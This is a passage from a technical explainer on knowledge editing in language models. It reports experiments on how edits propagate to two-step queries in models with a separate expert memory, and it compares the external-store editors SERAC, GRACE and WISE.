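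Niu compared four designs. The plain model has 12 layers. The looped model has three layers and runs them four times. The other two add a shared memory to the plain or the looped model, which reads it three times while computing an answer. The memory consists of 128 small MLPs, called experts. At each reading, a router picks two experts for the current vector h, and the model adds their weighted output to h.

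The test uses two-step queries, like the earlier question about the chemical symbol of the element Curie discovered. If an edit changes the first fact from radium to neon, the edit counts as propagating only if the answer changes from "Ra" to "Ne".

To find where the memory stores a fact, Niu asked the looped model with memory a direct question about the fact and noted which expert the router weighted most heavily. That expert received 93 to 98 per cent of the weight. When Niu switched it off every time the model read the memory, the model recalled only 17 per cent of the tested facts on average. Switching off a different expert made no difference. For every fact tested, the model used the same expert when the fact was the second step of a two-step query. The model therefore reads a fact from the same location for both kinds of query, whereas a pretrained model might use a second copy for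 two-step queries.

An expert's output is a weighted sum of 320 value rows. Niu edited only the row wⱼ with the largest weight hⱼ (ignoring sign) for the fact in question:

wⱼ ← wⱼ + α · sign(hⱼ) · d

d = (u_neon − u_radium) / ‖u_neon − u_radium‖

Here u_neon and u_radium are the rows of the output matrix for the two words, and α is the strength of the edit, which Niu raised until the direct answer changed. The router and all the other weights stay the same, so nothing before the memory changes, and the model reaches the edited row on its first reading exactly as it did before. In the models without a memory, Niu wrote the same direction d into a few columns of an MLP output matrix.

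Niu trained each design five times from different random starting points. The ranges in the table go from the worst run to the best. The last two columns count only edits that succeeded on the direct question.

| Design | Edits that change the direct answer | Successful edits that propagate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 0–3% | 1% |
| Looped | 100% | 4–30% | 13% |
| Plain with memory | 68–100% | 71–96% | 81% |
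| Looped with memory | 74–100% | 78–92% | 86% |

Only the models with a memory had failed edits, so leaving those edits out favours them. Counting the failures would lower their worst run to about 48 per cent, which is still above the best run without a memory. The loop makes little visible difference once a model has a memory, though five runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The plain model's result is weaker evidence than it looks. In training, it never learned to combine facts in the held-out two-step queries, while the other three designs did in every run. The editing test therefore used the kind of query seen in training, and Niu says the plain model had memorised its answers to these. A model that has memorised "Ra" as the answer to the whole query would be expected to keep giving that answer after the fact about Curie is edited, even if the edit replaced that fact perfectly.

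The looped model is a better comparison because it can combine facts. Its edits still rarely propagated, with only one run above 11 per cent. Late lookup, one explanation for why pretrained models fail two-step questions, can't be the cause here, because the edited fact comes first and the query names its subject. But Niu located facts much more carefully in the looped model with memory than in the one without, and acknowledges that a wider search for editing sites might improve results in the model without memory.

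The direction d only raises the score of "neon" and lowers that of "radium". Even so, in the models with a memory, later computation could usually use the new value to look up neon's symbol, not just output it as an answer. Whether later computation can use a new value therefore depends on what the rest of the model learned to do with values written at that location.

This precision came with side effects on other facts. In a separate test on 50 unrelated facts, edits to the looped model with memory changed about 1.5 per cent of the answers, while edits to the two models without a memory changed none. Each expert holds about 312 facts on average, and editing one row changed 6 to 30 per cent of the tested facts that shared the expert. Editing all 320 rows raised this to between 78 and 92 per cent without making the edit work or propagate better. Facts with internal vectors more similar to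 that of the edited fact were more likely to change. The edit changed 5 per cent of facts with a cosine similarity below 0.2, 21 per cent of those between 0.2 and 0.4, and half of those between 0.4 and 0.6.

This is the same kind of leakage that ROME's formula predicts for overlapping keys. A separate memory reduces it but doesn't remove it.

Niu also replaced the 128 experts with 13, each holding about 3,077 facts, to test whether the results depend on a finely divided memory. Average propagation in the looped model fell from 86 to 78 per cent, still far above the models without a memory. Edits also became less precise, as the share of unrelated answers that changed rose from 1.5 to about 5 per cent.

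Because the router and the experts have separate weights, Niu could also damage storage and access independently. Setting the experts' weights to zero reduced recall of single facts from 99.8 to 2 per cent. Setting the router's weights to zero reduced it to 1.3 per cent, although the experts were intact and the router is only about 0.15 per cent of the size of the memory. Facts can therefore remain in this model's weights even when it can recall almost none of them.

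Partial damage affected reasoning before recall. After Niu deleted a random quarter of the experts' weights, the model still recalled 99.7 per cent of single facts, but its accuracy on unfamiliar two-step queries fell from 81 to 52 per cent. With half the weights deleted, recall fell to 79 per cent and two-step accuracy to 2 per cent. Testing only the recall of single facts can therefore miss much of the damage.

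Even here, the edit may not completely erase the old fact, because it adds to the row instead of replacing it. The model also still recalled 33 per cent of its facts when Niu switched off the whole memory, so the other layers hold those facts. Niu didn't test whether the old object could be recovered after an edit.

Niu acknowledges several limits. The study uses five runs per design, synthetic data and only two-step queries. The memory has many experts because this makes facts easier to address, and the four designs in the main comparison aren't matched for size. The results show that an edit can propagate if a model keeps facts in a writable place that it rereads, but they don't show that pretrained language models have such places.

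### Editors that add a store and leave the old one alone

A separate memory can also be added after training. SERAC, GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and add a store of edits, with a rule for when to consult it. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) groups them together because each makes a routing decision.

SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced, keeps the edits as text. A small classifier g estimates the probability that a question x falls within the scope of each stored edit, and z is the edit that scores highest. The answer is then

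base(x) if g(z, x) < 0.5

h(z, x) if g(z, x) ≥ 0.5

where "base" is the original model and h is a second, smaller model that reads the edit together with the question. If someone asks what Marie Curie discovered, the classifier should pick out the edit about neon, and h should answer "neon". The original model takes no part in this answer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one can attach the same trained editor to a different model without modification, so the editor can't depend on where any particular model stores the link to radium.

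GRACE, described in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), attaches a list of keys and values to one layer of the network and gives each key a radius. If the model's activation at that layer falls within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the activation with that key's value. Otherwise the model runs as usual. When a new edit falls within the radius of an existing key but needs a different answer, GRACE shrinks that radius and adds a new key.

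Under this rule, a question gets all of the new value or none of it, whereas ROME's edits can leak partially into other questions. But the radius is hard to choose. Suppose a question about Pierre Curie is 0.9 from the stored key and a reworded question about Marie is 1.0 from it. Any radius large enough to include the reworded question will also include the one about Pierre.

WISE is closer to ordinary weight editing. According to *HoReN* (2026), WISE copies the value matrix of one middle or late MLP layer and edits only the copy. For each token, it measures how differently the copy and the original respond, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold. *WISE* (2024) reports tests in which almost all unrelated questions scored low on this measure, while the model used the copy for edited prompts and unseen rewordings. Even if an edit completely overwrote the link to radium in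 the copy, the original matrix would still have it.

*WISE* presents this design as a response to a conflict between efficacy, generalisation and specificity, which methods that edit either the weights or the activations can't achieve together over a long series of edits. But the design's success depends on the router. If the router doesn't send a question about Curie to the copy, the model answers "radium", as it did before the edit.

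All three editors keep the original reading weights and protect other facts as long as the routing rule works, but they change the path to the edited fact. Editing Niu's memory doesn't change that path, because the model learned to use the memory during training. The memory also holds most of the model's facts, so an edit there changes the main copy. An external store leaves the main copy in place, so switching off the store brings the old answer back.

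This makes external editors useful for checking recovery methods, because the researcher knows that the old fact is intact. If a trained prefix can detect surviving facts, it should recover "radium" from a model edited with GRACE. Checking for false positives requires a model trained on synthetic biographies that never mention a given person's employer. If the same method "recovers" an employer for that person more often than guessing would, it is supplying likely answers rather than stored ones.
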